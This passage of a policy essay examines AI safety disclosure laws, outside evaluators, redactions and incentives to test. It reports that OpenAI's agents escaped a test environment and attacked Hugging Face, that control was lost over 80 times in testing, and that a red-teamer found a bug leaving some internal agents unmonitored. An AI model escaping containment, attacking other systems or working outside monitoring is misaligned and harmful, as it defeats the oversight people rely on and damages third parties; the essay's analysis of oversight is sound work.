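In July, in the most serious incident so far, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not consider the attack serious enough for mandatory reporting under the Act. Legislators had narrowed several reportable categories to incidents that cause actual harm, and loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody.

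The state has used other laws instead. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued the company in November. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of every incident.

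No court has yet tested these allegations, but the case shows why a general law against misleading the public can be more useful than a specialised one. Under a general law, the state can challenge a reassuring statement about testing without first proving that the tests posed a catastrophic risk.

### Rules elsewhere

Under the European Union's code of practice, the confidential model report that goes to the AI Office must describe how the developer uses the model, including to develop and oversee other models. This partly overlaps with California's quarterly summaries, but the information appears in a report about a particular model. The code also generally requires independent outside evaluators to test the most capable models, whereas SB 53 only requires a developer to disclose the extent to which it involved outside evaluators.

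New York has also passed a law, the RAISE Act. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and Illinois laws; all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Charnock and colleagues count it among the laws that require developers to report privately to a regulator.

Illinois goes further on outside checking. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, its SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. Such an audit could have settled whether OpenAI's missing risk tiers violated its own framework. It would be less useful against a developer that fully followed a weak framework.

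Outside auditing is voluntary at the federal level. Companies signed an accord with the White House in September 2026, and Reuters reported in December that six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

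### An outsider who reads the full version

Customers usually see only one version of a report, so they can't apply the earlier test for suspicious differences between versions. An evaluator with the full report can apply it for them and say whether anything important is missing.

Suppose a developer publishes 100 redacted reports, and 30 of them hide something that would change a customer's decision. An evaluator who reads the full versions correctly clears 63 of the other 70, but also clears 6 of the 30 by mistake or out of politeness. Of the 69 cleared reports, 9% hide something important, compared with 77% of the 31 that the evaluator doesn't clear.

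Now suppose the developer can stop the evaluator from commenting on those 31. Customers who know that an evaluator read the report can infer from the evaluator's silence that something is probably wrong, but those who don't know have no reason to move from 30%. The developer therefore gains most from a veto if it can also keep the review secret.

METR's agreements with developers have varied a good deal on these points.

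| Review | What METR could see | Who controlled the published version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sabotage report, 2025 | Existing internal documents and answers to its questions | Anthropic made the redactions, and METR commented on them |
| Four-company pilot, early 2026 | Unpublished information from each company | METR could publish without the companies' approval |
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, summer 2026 | Six days on site with Redwood Research, another evaluator | OpenAI could redact any unpublished information beyond an agreed description of the review |
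| Anthropic's research speed, autumn 2026 | Unreleased models' scores, training data and interviews | Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, and METR said so |

Even when evaluators are free to publish, readers may not be able to see what is missing. In its report on the four companies, METR said in general terms that it had removed some supporting details, but it didn't mark each gap. In the OpenAI investigation, OpenAI had much wider powers to redact, but the evaluators explained what the redactions meant for their conclusions. They also disclosed limits on their own access, such as being unable to question the model involved in the attack.

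Readers need to know whether redactions affected an evaluator's conclusions and whether the developer showed the evaluator the relevant logs. An evaluator that says no redaction affected its conclusions may still have reached the wrong ones because it never saw those logs.

### The terms of access

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that outside evaluators work inside a developer with much the same access as an employee who assesses risks. They can look for results the developer left out of every report, which comparing the reports would not reveal. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. He found several previously unknown weaknesses. One was a bug that had left some agents' work unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day.

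*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes four levels of publication.

| Level | What the public learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not even that the review happened | No outside pressure to fix anything |
| A statement | Who reviewed the developer, when and for what purpose | Readers may mistake the review for an endorsement |
| A summary | The main findings, the evaluators' access and their recommendations | Readers can't examine the evidence |
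| A detailed report | The methods, evidence and unresolved questions as well | More work, and more sensitive information at risk |

It recommends a detailed report at least every three months. The developer would have a limited time to correct errors and request redactions, but the evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting developers redact sensitive security, legal, commercial or third-party information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable.

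Allowing redactions for commercial sensitivity could remove much of this protection, because nearly any evidence of a serious fault might make customers leave and so qualify. A narrower rule would allow a commercial redaction only if a competitor could use the information to improve its own products.

The timing of a review also affects what the evaluators see. A developer that can choose the date may invite them when it expects good results, which is another form of selection. Fixed dates prevent this but give the developer time to prepare. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes a permanent presence instead, with extra investigations after serious incidents. Regulators in other industries already do this. The US nuclear regulator keeps at least two inspectors at each power plant, and federal bank examiners are always on site at the largest banks.

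Evaluators also need somewhere to take a serious finding if the developer ignores it. Under the proposal, they would go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to the government. The government could then receive a nearly complete report even if most of the details were too sensitive to publish.

### Different readers, different levels of detail

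A developer can also decide in advance what each kind of reader will see, in what are often called *disclosure tiers*. Navaie proposes a ladder with four levels, along with a procedure for settling disputes about information that might be dangerous to release. The two bad chemistry results could be divided up like this:

| Reader | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Public and customers | The fact that the model gave dangerous help in two tests, how often, and whether the safeguards stopped it |
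| Outside evaluators | The requests and the model's answers, which they read on the developer's premises |
| Regulator | The evaluators' full conclusions, and the sensitive details it needs to check them |

Every reader gets the same conclusion, and the tiers differ only in the supporting detail. If the developer had told the public only that it had "completed chemistry testing", it would have been using the tiers to hide the result.

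Access tiers can also differ in when they receive information. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer could immediately tell auditors and regulators how its internal models are related to its released ones, then tell the public after a short delay. This works well if the information soon loses its commercial value, but badly if customers must make an irreversible decision during the delay.

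### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) showed that forcing sellers to reveal their test results can leave buyers knowing less. A seller that must disclose any results can credibly say it has none, so it may prefer not to test.

A variation on the unravelling example shows why. Developers' scores are still spread evenly from 0 to 1, but developers must now run a test to learn them. The test costs 0.05 on the same scale, and nobody else can see whether a developer has run it.

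Suppose first that disclosure is voluntary. If the audience thought that a silent developer hadn't run the test, it would value that developer's model at 0.5. The developer could then test in secret, publish any score above 0.5 and hide the rest. Half the time it would publish a score averaging 0.75, and half the time it would stay silent and get 0.5. That averages 0.625, or 0.575 after the cost of the test, which is more than the 0.5 it would get without testing. The audience can work this out, so the usual unravelling follows, and every developer tests its model and publishes the result. Developers then average 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45.

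If the law requires a developer to publish any result it has, silence can only mean that it ran no test, so the audience values silence at 0.5. A developer that tests still averages 0.45, so it does better by not testing, and the audience learns nothing.

| Rule | Does the developer test? | What the audience learns | Developer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | Yes | The exact result | 0.45 |
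| Compulsory disclosure of any result | No | Nothing | 0.50 |
| Compulsory testing and disclosure | Yes | The exact result | 0.45 |

With these numbers, voluntary disclosure leads to a test whenever the cost is below 0.125, while compulsory disclosure never does. The developer would welcome the compulsory rule because it gives them a believable excuse for silence.

The argument is weaker when readers are too trusting, as many were in Jin, Luca and Martin's experiment. If readers always treat silence as a score of 0.5, then under voluntary disclosure the developer tests its model and hides every score below 0.5. Those hidden scores average 0.25, so readers greatly overestimate the worst models. Under compulsory disclosure readers learn nothing, but their estimate is right on average.

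The simplest solution is to require developers to run the test as well as report the result, as in the last row of the table. SB 53 does this only in part, because a developer must follow its published framework but largely chooses which tests to put in it. A regulator can get the same effect by refusing to approve untested models, because testing is well worth the 0.05 it takes if silence is worth 0 instead of 0.5.

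A developer will run the test under any of these rules if it expects an undiscovered fault to cost it more than 0.05 in lawsuits and lost customers. This incentive works better for faults customers would soon notice, such as frequent leaks, than for a small chance of a catastrophe. Evaluators who can run their own tests on site make deliberate ignorance harder still, because the developer is no longer the only one deciding what anyone finds out.

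### Evaluators who want to be invited back

An evaluator that depends on a developer for access may soften its findings, even if it takes no money. The developer can invite someone else next time or offer less access. Evaluators may also hope to work for the companies they assess.

The supply of experts is small. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and colleagues, recommends how California should implement its law. One of its writers has since moved to Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. Another writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' confidential reports. Ziosi and colleagues disclose all this, and these moves aren't evidence of bias. But a rule that excluded everyone with ties to a developer might leave too few people to do the work.

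*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests ways to reduce the pressure. Evaluators could disclose their connections, refuse any payment that depends on the outcome, and wait some time before joining a company they had assessed. A contract could set their access in advance, so the developer couldn't restrict it after an awkward discovery. It could also protect them from lawsuits over work within the agreed limits. Rotating evaluators would stop them from becoming too friendly with the developer, although each new team would have to learn how the developer's systems work.

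None of these measures removes the developer's power to end a voluntary arrangement. A law like Illinois's limits that power by requiring the developer to let an auditor in. The developer can still choose a lenient auditor, so a regulator could go further by assigning the auditor or having a second evaluator repeat a sample of the work. METR's record is mildly encouraging, because it has published conclusions less reassuring than Anthropic's while continuing to rely on Anthropic for access. But one evaluator's behaviour while the whole industry is watching doesn't show what less prominent auditors will do once the work becomes routine.

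### When publicity helps attackers and competitors

Publishing everything would remove the differences between audiences, but it could also help attackers. Disclosure tiers mostly answer this objection.

Competition is harder to deal with because publishing the conclusion can itself cause harm. If a developer announces that AI has doubled its rate of progress, its competitors learn that the approach works and may rush to copy it. Figures on computing power raise the same worry, and Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a broad summary or a relative measure and giving the exact numbers to regulators and outside evaluators.

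But the public also needs to know about a sudden acceleration, and competitors may already have guessed it from their own research. If a developer still thinks the conclusion is too dangerous to publish, it can give the regulator its full reasoning and agree on a publication date. Until then, it should say publicly that it is withholding its estimate, and not publish a more reassuring one.
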